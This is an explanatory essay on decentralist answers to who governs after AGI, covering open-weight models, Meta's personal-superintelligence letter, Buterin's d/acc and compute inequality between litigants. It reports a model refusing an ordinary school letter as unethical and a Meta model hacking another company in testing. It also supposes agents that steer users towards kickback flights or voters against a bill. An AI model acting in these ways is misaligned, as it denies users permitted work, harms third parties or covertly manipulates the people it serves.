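# Decentralist visions of who governs after AGI: open weights, personal superintelligence and d/acc

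## What is the decentralist answer to who governs after AGI?

Decentralists hold that the safest world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one in which no single company, state or machine has a decisive share of the technology. AGI is an AI system that roughly matches the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence is one that exceeds them. Neither threshold is sharp, so people argue about whether a given system has crossed it. The two best-known decentralists are Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly, with no central owner). They disagree about a good deal, but they mostly share a distrust of anyone who asks for sole control of the technology.

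### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model's output fits the training data. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning chips and the electricity to power them. Training a frontier model, one of the strongest of its day, occupies large data centres for weeks or months. Answering one person's questions with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so people can run models that they could never have trained.

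Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's servers. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model in December 2026 according to Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #197*, 2026). A programmer can ask it to find a bug in her code, but OpenAI can refuse the request, change the model overnight or close her account.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as one from Meta's Llama series. They can then run the model offline on their own machine and train it further on their own files. They can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall their copy.

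A fully open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes its OLMo models this way. Researchers can check whether test questions appeared in the training data. They can also change the data and retrain the model from scratch, if they can pay for the compute. Zuckerberg calls Meta's releases "open source", but Meta did not release the Llama training data, so "open-weight" is the accurate term.

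The strongest models are closed. Mowshowitz writes that the closed models of American firms have a large lead, and he seems glad of it. He expects AI to gain capabilities that nobody planned for, some of them frightening, and he thinks they would be more frightening without that lead.

### The worry about consent

Rulers have always depended on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. A king needs soldiers and taxpayers, a president needs officials who carry out orders, and a company needs staff. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of all these people. Whoever controls the strongest AI may then no longer need anyone else's consent, which is what decentralists fear most.

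Employees can check an AI company's leaders by threatening to quit, but that check would largely disappear if the company's models did the research. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. In *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, Roberts (2023) quotes Buterin at length. Buterin complained that an unaccountable board of five "made key decisions based on secret information" and explained nothing until employees threatened to quit en masse. His complaint is about the board, but the case also shows that the employees had power only because OpenAI could not do without them.

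The worry does not depend on expecting superintelligence soon. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) distinguishes two schools. The first expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution, and Buterin reminds its members what the nineteenth century was like for countries that had not industrialised when their opponents had. On that view, the danger is that a small group in one country will decide who becomes a first-class or second-class citizen of the new world. The second school thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and for them the puzzle is why anyone who believes this would keep building at full speed. Buterin claims only medium confidence in any of this.

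Buterin had earlier put the question to his own followers. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) describes polls on three platforms in which he asked whether people would rather see one party monopolise a dangerous technology or see everyone wait ten years for it. He offered three different monopolists, and each time respondents chose delay by an overwhelming margin. The result is weak evidence of what most people would choose, because the followers of a cryptocurrency founder are not a representative sample. Buterin was surprised by it and took it partly as a warning that people had begun to forget how much is lost in a decade's delay.

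### Two rival answers

One rival answer is to trust a leading company. On this view, developers who take the danger seriously should stay ahead and use their lead to make superintelligence safe before they release it. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the essayist Scott Alexander defends a version of this, Plan C, as the fallback if efforts at a global pause fail.

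The other is a state-led project, in which a government, alone or with allies, takes charge of frontier development, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Its supporters argue that enforcing any rule about superintelligence will require force, that states already have a legal monopoly on it, and that at least some states answer to voters.

Decentralists object to both because everyone outside the project has to hope that the people inside it are good and will stay good. An opinion piece in Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes Buterin's 2023 complaint about plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". Zuckerberg goes further in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter of August 2026. He argues that people's values conflict, so any single system would have to favour some people's values over others', and there can be "no such thing as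 a singular benevolent superintelligence".

### Access, production and rule-making

"Decentralised AI" can mean decentralising any of three things. *Access* is the ability to use AI. *Production* is the ability to build it, above all to train the next frontier model. *Rule-making* is the authority to make and enforce collective rules that bind even people who never agreed to them.

Access to a technology can spread widely while its production stays concentrated. Billions of people own a smartphone, but only a handful of factories can make its processor. Similarly, someone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it as she likes but needs a data centre to train its successor.

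AI production can spread across many developers without anyone gaining the power to make rules. Suppose ten laboratories in five countries each train a frontier model and none dominates, as decentralists want. If one then decides to sell help with nerve agents, the other nine have no authority to stop it. Power over the rules can also be shared more widely than production or access. For example, an elected parliament could have full authority over a single closed model that one laboratory built and few people may use.

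Zuckerberg's 2026 letter shows how much the three can differ within one proposal. He promises everyone a personal agent, with free versions for billions of people. He leaves it to Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud companies to build enough compute. Meta's board gets the power to approve the safety criteria for the company's releases, and governments continue to make the law. Access would be very wide but production quite concentrated, and users of the free agent would gain no vote on how Meta trains it.

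Wider access may still help with production and rule-making, though it doesn't guarantee gains in either. A small developer that can query a strong model can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, which Zuckerberg wants American policy to protect. Governments and employers might also find it harder to push around people who have capable agents, and Zuckerberg's case relies heavily on this hope.

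Rule-making can be decentralised in two ways. Many separate rule-makers can each govern their own territory, or many people can share in making one common rule. For most purposes a decentralist can accept either. The choice matters a great deal when one person's misuse could kill many, because separate rule-makers then protect everybody only as well as the laxest of them does. The trade outlet ChainCatcher (2025), in *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"*, reports that Buterin proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and also a very strong common rule, a worldwide "soft pause" on hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

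### Andreessen, Buterin and Meta

The current argument began with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which is barely about governance. It sets out a creed for people who want technology to go faster, in short declarations, most of them beginning "We believe". Marc Andreessen co-founded the web-browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm a16z.

Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that growth has to come from technology. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that markets steer technology better than planners can, because knowledge of what people want and can do is scattered among the people themselves and no central office can collect it. Technology and markets together form what he calls, after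 the philosopher Nick Land, the "techno-capital machine", in which falling prices free up purchasing power, which creates new demand and draws in more invention. He calls deliberately pushing this process along "accelerationism". He writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of what he describes as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society.

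Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the online movement with the same creed. It grew around pseudonymous accounts, and Andreessen lists two of them, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, among his "patron saints" alongside Hayek, Land and Adam Smith. Its usual opponents are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them want AI development to slow down. The writer in Unchained saw the fight over Altman's dismissal as a clash between these two groups, and thought both ultimately led to authoritarianism.

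The manifesto leaves a large gap in its answer to who governs. Andreessen lists monopolies and cartels among his enemies, alongside statism and central planning, but he offers no protection against them beyond asserting that markets prevent them. Buterin replies, as Unchained reports, that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies (industries in which one large supplier can undercut all the others), and that leaving AI to the market would probably produce one too. The enormous fixed cost of training a frontier model makes this a serious objection. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. But that estimate concerns who benefits, and people can benefit enormously from a system they have no say in. Even the argument from Hayek is less secure than it was,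 because it describes human planners, and a superintelligence might gather and use far more of society's scattered knowledge than any ministry could.

Andreessen insists that his philosophy is neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims the day after the manifesto was published, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto has stayed in circulation, and on 1 January 2026 a16z reposted its podcast episode about it, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

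Buterin published a friendly reply to Andreessen's manifesto six weeks later. He agrees that technology has done vast good and that delaying it does serious harm, but he argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people pursuing profit will not automatically choose those. He therefore proposes d/acc, a programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence and need no central controller. Unchained quotes him calling it a subspecies of e/acc, only "much more selective and intentional". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thought Buterin's essay brought together ideas that people usually treat as opposed, and could not be reduced to "stop" or "go faster".

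Zuckerberg first defended releasing the weights of Meta's own models, and since 2025 he has promised a superintelligence that serves each person's own goals. He wants power spread among individuals and firms, but he also wants the United States and its allies ahead of everyone else, with export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories. Andreessen likewise calls a technologically strong America a force for good. Buterin is wary of this. In 2023 he objected to the e/acc enthusiasm for military technology because it assumes that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, and by 2026 he was expressing sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China. A world in which every American has a superintelligent agent and other countries lag years behind would satisfy much of Zuckerberg's programme, but Buterin would see in it the concentration of power he set out to prevent.

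### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

- **16 October 2023.** Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.
- **27 November 2023.** Buterin, *My techno-optimism*, which introduces d/acc.
- **23 July 2024.** Zuckerberg, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's case for releasing model weights.
- **5 January 2025.** Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, restates the aim as favouring defence over harm and dispersing power instead of leaving an elite to judge for everyone.
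- **30 July 2025.** Zuckerberg, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, promises superintelligence for everyone and adds that Meta will be careful about what it open-sources.
- **10 August 2026.** Zuckerberg, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, makes "balance of power" the basis of safety.
- **By 2 November 2026.** Alexander, *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness": leaving or halting frontier AI work whatever rivals do, and saying publicly why. Mowshowitz published his reply on 2 November.
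- **28 November 2026.** Buterin, *Contra Scott on SURA*, an attack on Plan C.

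## How does Meta's argument for superintelligence in everyone's hands work?

Zuckerberg made Meta's case in four texts, and his focus changed over time. In 2024 he wanted to spread model weights, and in 2025 he wanted to spread personal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. By August 2026 he was arguing about the balance of power in society.

### From open weights to personal agents

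*Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) reads mostly like a pitch to programmers. Zuckerberg compared AI to operating systems. Computer companies once sold closed versions of Unix, until Linux, a free alternative that anyone could modify, overtook them. He expected open models to win for similar reasons, since developers could train them on private data, run them cheaply and not worry that a supplier would change the terms. Meta would also avoid depending on a rival's closed AI the way its phone apps depend on Apple. His safety argument was that wide release would give everyone models of roughly the same generation, so governments and large institutions could use their greater compute to keep smaller bad actors in check.

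That argument relies on inequality, because it works only if the police are more powerful than the criminals. Zuckerberg still made the argument in 2026, but he also used thought experiments in which everyone is equal, and these are hard to reconcile with it.

A year after the first text, Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* turned to what people should use superintelligence for. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He wanted each person to have an agent that understood their goals and helped achieve them, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. People would then have an account on Meta's servers instead of a copy of the model.

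In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) assumed superintelligence would arrive and asked who would have access to it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he rejected the idea that either AI systems or a small group of experts should decide what is best for society. He argued that elections and markets show that people want different things from life, so they should choose for themselves what to do with the technology. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed* quotes him as expecting more jobs and more people in small firms if superintelligence spreads widely, but saying that a tilt towards automation could hurt employment.

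The much longer letter that followed on 10 August contains the whole argument. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* describes such manifestos by executives as more philosophical than technical. That description is fair, and this letter should be judged as philosophy.

### LeCun and the free press

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and now chairs AMI Labs, reached a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he predicted that AI assistants would soon mediate everything people do online, and that the systems behind them would then hold most human knowledge. He argued that no such system can be unbiased, because people disagree about too much, and a company that corrects its model's bias in one direction will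 look biased to somebody else. Democracies have dealt with the same problem in newspapers by letting many papers publish instead of looking for a single neutral one.

Only a few companies can afford to train a base model, the general-purpose model that others then specialise. LeCun therefore wanted some of those companies to release their models' weights so that any group could fine-tune the models (train them a little further on its own material). He mentioned a project to make Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages. Another aimed to give people in Senegal medical information in local languages, because the country has very few doctors per head.

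Lex Fridman, the interviewer, wondered whether left-wing and right-wing voters would each pick a model that agreed with them and become more divided. LeCun accepted that some limits were needed and wanted every system to share a minimum set of guardrails that everybody could agree on, to which communities could add their own. These guardrails might stop dangerous output, but they would do little to reduce political division.

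In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun predicted that one or two open platforms would dominate, much as Linux runs most of the world's servers, with a few closed ones serving niches. Thousands of assistants built on the same base model could all inherit its blind spots. As a remedy, he proposed that countries train the base model jointly, each keeping its data at home and sharing only parameters. Since leaving Meta, he has pursued a similar idea through Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's effort to develop open models through global collaboration.

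The newspaper comparison works well for knowledge, because a reader gains from a second newspaper even if it is much smaller than the first. It works less well for agents that act. LeCun has also compared language models to the printing press, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, but a printing press cannot take actions such as suing someone or breaking into a server. The newspaper comparison also gives little support to a personal agent that Meta runs, since LeCun's complaint was about leaving people's whole information diet to a few companies on the American west coast.

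### The 2026 argument in steps

Zuckerberg does not number his premises, but the argument of Meta's August letter comes to this:

1. People's values conflict, and they would make different trade-offs on important questions.
2. No single system can therefore be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check each other, and good outcomes tend to follow.
4. So superintelligence must be widely distributed, in a way that favours individuals over institutions.

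The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second depends on what "benevolent" means. If a benevolent system must give everyone what they want, no system can be benevolent, but neither can a judge, who disappoints one side in every case. Yet people with opposed values live under one legal system, and many of them think it fair. Zuckerberg could answer that judges face appeals and can lose their posts, while nobody could overrule a superintelligence. That is a good answer, but it is an objection to unchecked power, which would apply even in a society whose members all agreed.

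His evidence for the third premise is Western democratic government and the market economy. In both, competitors follow rules that none of them can change alone, and a court or regulator can punish those who cheat. Without such rules, competing interests may fight. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, illustrates this with the television series *House of the Dragon*. In the series, one family with a near-monopoly on dragons enforces a brutal peace, then splits into two sides that both have dragons and fight a ruinous civil war. The example shows how a balance of power can be bloody, but it is fiction and not evidence about AI.

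Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. They are reasons to avoid a single superintelligence, but a dozen rival laboratories would achieve that, as would a group of governments that could veto one another, even if ordinary people had only limited access. To get from "more than one" to "everyone", Zuckerberg adds that restricting what individuals can do leads towards centralisation. That may be true, but he mostly just asserts it.

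It is also unclear what counts as one system. If a billion people use agents that run on one Meta model, all the agents have the same safety limits, which Meta chose. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone's hands* made the related objection to the op-ed that access gives users no control over the infrastructure, safeguards or limits behind the service. Zuckerberg writes that several frontier laboratories whose models have different values would further enhance the balance, but his second premise seems to make them necessary.

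He then applies the argument to Meta. Most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, he writes, so institutions will gain power if those laboratories lead, and individuals will gain it if Meta leads. Platformer's columnist points out that this conveniently makes Meta's commercial plan the safest future for the world. The argument could still be sound, but this step is weak because many individuals already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

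### One lawyer, or a lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg supports his third premise with three thought experiments. In the first, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives her an unfair advantage in court even when she is in the wrong. He argues that if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money behind it.

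The second concerns cybersecurity. A lone owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure and update their systems. The third concerns business. A single firm with superintelligence would outcompete all others, while a market where everyone had it would produce more new things and spread prosperity more widely.

All three compare one holder with equal holders. They leave out the most likely case, in which everyone has some superintelligence and a few have vastly more, which Zuckerberg describes elsewhere in the letter. Anyone who wanted more compute than the free version allows would buy it in an auction that directs capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". An auction measures value by what bidders will pay, so a bank could outbid a customer who is suing it.

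He adds that the police and the army would have more compute than criminals and sometimes better models. That advantage is reassuring when the government is chasing a terrorist, but the government would also have it over a defendant in a criminal trial, where the lawyer experiment assumed the two sides were equal.

Inequality matters more in some of the three cases than in others. In business, customers can gain from a much stronger firm's products, so a large gap need not be ruinous. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic Inequality* how the gap could still reinforce itself, as a dominant firm's data improve its agents, which attract more users, who supply more data. They also describe the reverse, in which cheap agents let a start-up run operations that once needed a large staff. In cybersecurity, an attacker may need only one vulnerability, and wide access helps only if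 people install the patches. A lawsuit is the clearest test of whether inequality matters, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Same model, a thousand times the compute

Suppose two litigants use the same model, but one can afford 1,000 times as much compute as the other. Economists often describe contests like this with the formula p = x^r / (x^r + y^r), where p is the richer side's chance of winning, x is its spending on compute, y is the other side's spending, and r sets how strongly spending affects the outcome. At r = 0, spending has no effect and each side wins half the time. At r = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The richer side's chances are as follows.

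| Ratio of compute | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 76% | 56% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 97% | 67% |

Even with the same superintelligent lawyer as his opponent, the poorer litigant has almost no chance of winning at r = 1, but he wins one case in three at r = 0.1. These figures are illustrative, and the right value of r for a courtroom is unknown.

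The table also assumes that both sides have equally good cases, whereas Zuckerberg worried about people winning when they are wrong. Suppose the side with less compute has a case strong enough to win 90 per cent of the time against an opponent with equal compute, which is odds of nine to one. Against an opponent with 1,000 times its compute, its chance of winning falls to about 82 per cent if r = 0.1, and to less than 1 per cent if r = 1.

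Board games give some idea of where r might come from. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time, which is what the formula gives for r = 1. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a very crude game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago grows as a power of training compute. A player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength, so the exponent corresponds to r.

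Those results mostly concern training compute, whereas the two litigants share a trained model and differ in how long they can run it. When Jones gave a trained Hex model more compute to search for moves, its play improved and then levelled off. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, report sharply diminishing returns when language models spend more compute on a single task. These findings support Zuckerberg's argument. If everyone has the same model, a thousandfold gap in the compute used to run it may matter much less than a thousandfold gap in training compute, and the true figure could be nearer to 67 per cent than to 99.9.

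But Zuckerberg does not promise everyone the same model, and a rich litigant can spread her compute across a case instead of putting it all into one brief. She can search more documents and file more motions and appeals, each of which the other side must answer. Sharp and colleagues treat the number of agents as a source of advantage separate from their quality, although they add that returns may fall sharply when the agents are near-copies of one another.

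A lot depends on whether a user needs an agent that is good enough or one that is better than somebody else's. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, with hardware and algorithms improving for both. If the measure of performance has a ceiling, the gap between them eventually closes because the leader can't score above the ceiling. For example, any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion.

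A tenant who needs to know her rights, meet a deadline and fill in a form correctly is in a similar position. A free agent could be far better than having no lawyer. But if her landlord contests the case with a better agent, hers has to beat it, and a ceiling may not help her. Fogelson and colleagues treat such positional rewards as a limit of their framework, because a leader with a tiny edge may keep taking the whole prize.

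*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports some early evidence that weaker agents lose predictably when they negotiate with stronger ones. Proposed remedies include a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. A court could go further and cap the compute each side may use. These remedies might work, but someone would have to impose the cap on litigants who would rather keep their advantage, so giving everyone a lawyer would not be enough. Still, the result should be compared with today's courts, which are very unequal. Zuckerberg is probably right that many people would be better off than they are now, but he has not shown that the courts would be fair.

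### Alignment as serving the user

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Zuckerberg complains that most laboratories treat it as enforcing one central set of values. His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the ground that standardised testing was unethical. He instead defines alignment as making sure that agents share their user's goals and values, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

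The refusal is a good example of what annoys people about current models, and the new definition is appealing. It settles whose values an agent should follow, but engineers still need a way to make an agent follow anyone's values reliably, which is harder. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants governments to pause advanced AI development, asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something exponentially smarter than people. Platformer's columnist objects that Zuckerberg turns safety into a question about who has power, even though developers already struggle to constrain their agents in tests.

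The boundaries matter more than Zuckerberg's brief mention of them suggests. Suppose a user asks her agent to write a hundred fake reviews of a competitor's restaurant. An agent that only served its user would write them, so one that refuses is following someone else's values, presumably Meta's or a legislature's. Zuckerberg accepts that some limits must exist. He therefore disagrees with the other laboratories about how many there should be, and he leaves the power to set them with companies and governments.

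### Would adoption by billions show that alignment works?

Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so billions will adopt personal agents only if developers have solved alignment. He infers that if billions do adopt and scrutinise them, developers have solved alignment to individuals' interests. He thinks this should be enough to establish the balance of power that keeps everyone safe.

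The argument is valid, but its premise is doubtful. People must trust an agent to adopt it, but they can trust a product that does not deserve it. Suppose an agent books slightly more expensive flights because the airline pays its developer. The traveller never sees the cheaper flight and may be delighted with the service. A billion such travellers would be good evidence that the agent is pleasant and useful, but not much evidence that it acts in their interests.

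Meta would face this temptation. LeCun said in 2024 that Meta funds its services through advertising or business customers, and he imagined a pizzeria paying for a model that takes orders over WhatsApp. If Meta also supplies the customer's agent, it works for both sides of the sale. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its AI service, though it had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg promises a mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. That would remove the privacy worry, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if agents were quietly steering people.

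Meta's older products show that popularity does not settle whether a product serves its users' interests. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram. Yet according to Platformer, Meta now counts as a public nuisance in New Mexico because of the dangers its platforms pose to children, and four American states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties over related failures.

People who never use an agent can also get hurt. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the letter came out days after a Meta model hacked another company. Making agents more loyal to their users would not solve this sort of problem and could make it worse, because a perfectly loyal agent would also help a fraudster. Fogelson and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. Wide distribution may protect people if well-aligned systems can jointly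 fend off the bad ones, since safety then depends on how aligned the average system is. But if a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the worst system. Mass adoption is at best evidence about how aligned the average system is.

The best reply on Zuckerberg's behalf is that personal agents should only have to be better than what people have now, not perfect. Online platforms have great power over their users, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce it. Sharp and colleagues suggest that widely available agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate for their users. A traveller who suspected her agent of steering her could ask a rival company's agent to check the fare. Billions of people using agents for real tasks would also find faults that no laboratory had thought to test for. On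 this view, developers need only align agents well enough for the agents to keep one another honest.

This is convincing for faults that users can notice, if they can switch agents without losing years of stored history. The second agent would probably catch the overpriced flight. It is much less convincing when the harm falls on someone else or takes years to appear, or when rival agents share a flaw because their developers trained them in similar ways. Users also switch only after a failure, which is too late if the first failure is an engineered pandemic. Platformer's columnist found no explanation of how Zuckerberg's framework would handle one.

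## Has Meta acted as its argument requires?

If the world is safest when nobody has a decisive share of superintelligence, Meta should give away control of its models as well as access to them. It has partly done so by releasing downloadable versions of two Muse models since August 2026, including one it had promised, but it keeps its strongest models on its own servers.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta let people download its Llama models but set conditions on their use. For example, the licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which mainly affected its largest rivals. Daly, a software consultant, attacks Zuckerberg's August letter in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. Daly recalls that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, spent years calling such licences "open washing".

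Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. He said in 2024 that a big enough change in AI's capabilities might make open release unsafe, and in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its openness. Meta's next release, Muse Spark in April 2026, was a closed model. *Life After Llama* describes concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

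When Zuckerberg published his August letter, Meta's best model had been closed for four months. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer with one consumer graphics card. Sunnetci (2026) reports that it can carry out multi-step tasks offline while the user's data stay on the device. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. These terms are much looser than Llama's.

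Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a far larger model. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, notes that Meta had launched it as a closed model only five days before making the promise. Meta kept the promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) confirms that this is version 1.2 with extra safety training.

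The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it at home on two Apple Mac Studios, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes one byte, the model needs 816 gigabytes, which fits in the two machines' combined maximum memory. Few households own such machines, but several cloud companies rent out access to the model, so people can use it without depending on Meta's servers. The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing.

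Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched two stronger models, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the company's most capable. Meta offers them through its own services and intends to keep them proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons.

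None of this breaks a promise, because Zuckerberg promised only to release "some" models. He described the most dangerous scenario as labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, whereas Meta sells access to Muse Wonder. But if people are to check one another's power, they must also be able to check Meta's, which is hard for customers whose accounts Meta can close.

### A private mode, a board and an auction

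Zuckerberg gave no date or design for the private mode he promised in his August letter. He compared it to WhatsApp, where users' phones hold the keys and Meta's servers only pass along encrypted messages. An agent is harder to protect this way because the computer running it has to process unencrypted data. Meta could run the agent on the user's own device, or in sealed hardware that hides data from the server's owner.

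Even then, some information would leave the private mode. An agent that books a flight, for example, has to tell the airline who is flying. Daly asks what would happen to backups, advertising profiles and data that agents send to other companies, and notes that Meta agreed to a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. PPC Land, an advertising trade outlet, counts the private mode among the promises outsiders can check, since security researchers can test claims about encryption.

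Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a version of Meta's model that costs developers substantially less if they let Meta train on their inputs and outputs. The terms are clear and nobody has to accept them, but developers have to pay more for the privacy of keeping that data out of Meta's training.

The promise about Meta's board was more definite. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, so the independent directors would also review whether each release met the safety criteria they had approved. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it reported that the model had met the thresholds in its own safety framework, but did not mention the board. The directors may well have approved the release, but readers of the announcement could not tell. Meta published detailed test results with the model and promised a full evaluation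 report "soon". Publishing the full report first would have been better, because nobody can recall downloaded weights if the report reveals a problem.

The larger difficulty is that Zuckerberg controls the board. According to Meta's annual report, which Daly cites, he holds a majority of the votes and can therefore decide who becomes or remains a director. Meta has two classes of shares, and the class that Zuckerberg mostly holds carries ten votes a share, while the other carries one. A person who owned all the ten-vote shares could outvote everyone else with just over one-eleventh of the company's shares.

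Directors still have some power against such an owner. They can refuse to approve a release, dismiss him as chief executive, or resign and say why, and they have a legal duty to act in the company's interests even when he disagrees. But he can replace them at the next election, so they could not resist him for long. They could delay a release and make it embarrassing, which may sometimes be enough. Zuckerberg replies that the heads of all frontier laboratories have extensive authority over releases, and he invites the others to adopt similar structures. That is a fair point about his rivals, but it does not make Meta's board more independent.

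The new power is also limited to releases. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company in testing. Chan and Ortutay mention it alongside similar incidents at other developers, at least three in all. Release criteria would not have prevented the hack, since a model under test can do damage before anyone asks the board about releasing it.

Meta's promise of free access to agents has a similar gap. ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an AFP report, says that Meta launched a personal agent app in September and that only paying subscribers would get the Muse Wonder models in it. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's letter, which promised free versions but didn't promise everybody the best model. Even so, free and paying users would have agents of different quality.

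He also did not say how much compute Meta would set aside for free users before auctioning the rest. A generous amount would mean that even the poorest user always had a useful agent, but if free users got only what the bidders left over, their agents might become slow or weak whenever demand was high. Daly adds that an auction makes sense only while compute is scarce.

### One company running billions of agents

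If Meta kept all these promises, billions of people would have helpful agents, but Meta would run them on its servers, update them and set their limits. Daly objects that "giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two researchers in Singapore, likewise argue in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that Meta could make its users more capable and itself more powerful at the same time.

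This objection does not require the agents to be disloyal in any ordinary sense. If a parliament were debating a bill to break up Meta, Meta could adjust its model so that every agent described the bill slightly unfavourably. Each agent would still book the right flights and draft good letters, and no user would have much reason to complain. But Meta would have influenced a large part of the electorate in one evening. No single user's agent could do the same, and a billion agents would not restrain Meta if it could adjust them all.

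There is no evidence that Meta has done this with its agents, but it already spends heavily on politics. Casey Newton of Platformer reports that Meta has created four political action committees (groups that fund election campaigns) to fight state-level AI regulation, and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. He also finds that the four policies Zuckerberg requests in the letter match Meta's commercial interests: faster construction of data centres, continued limits on chip exports, looser rules on training data and legal protection for distillation.

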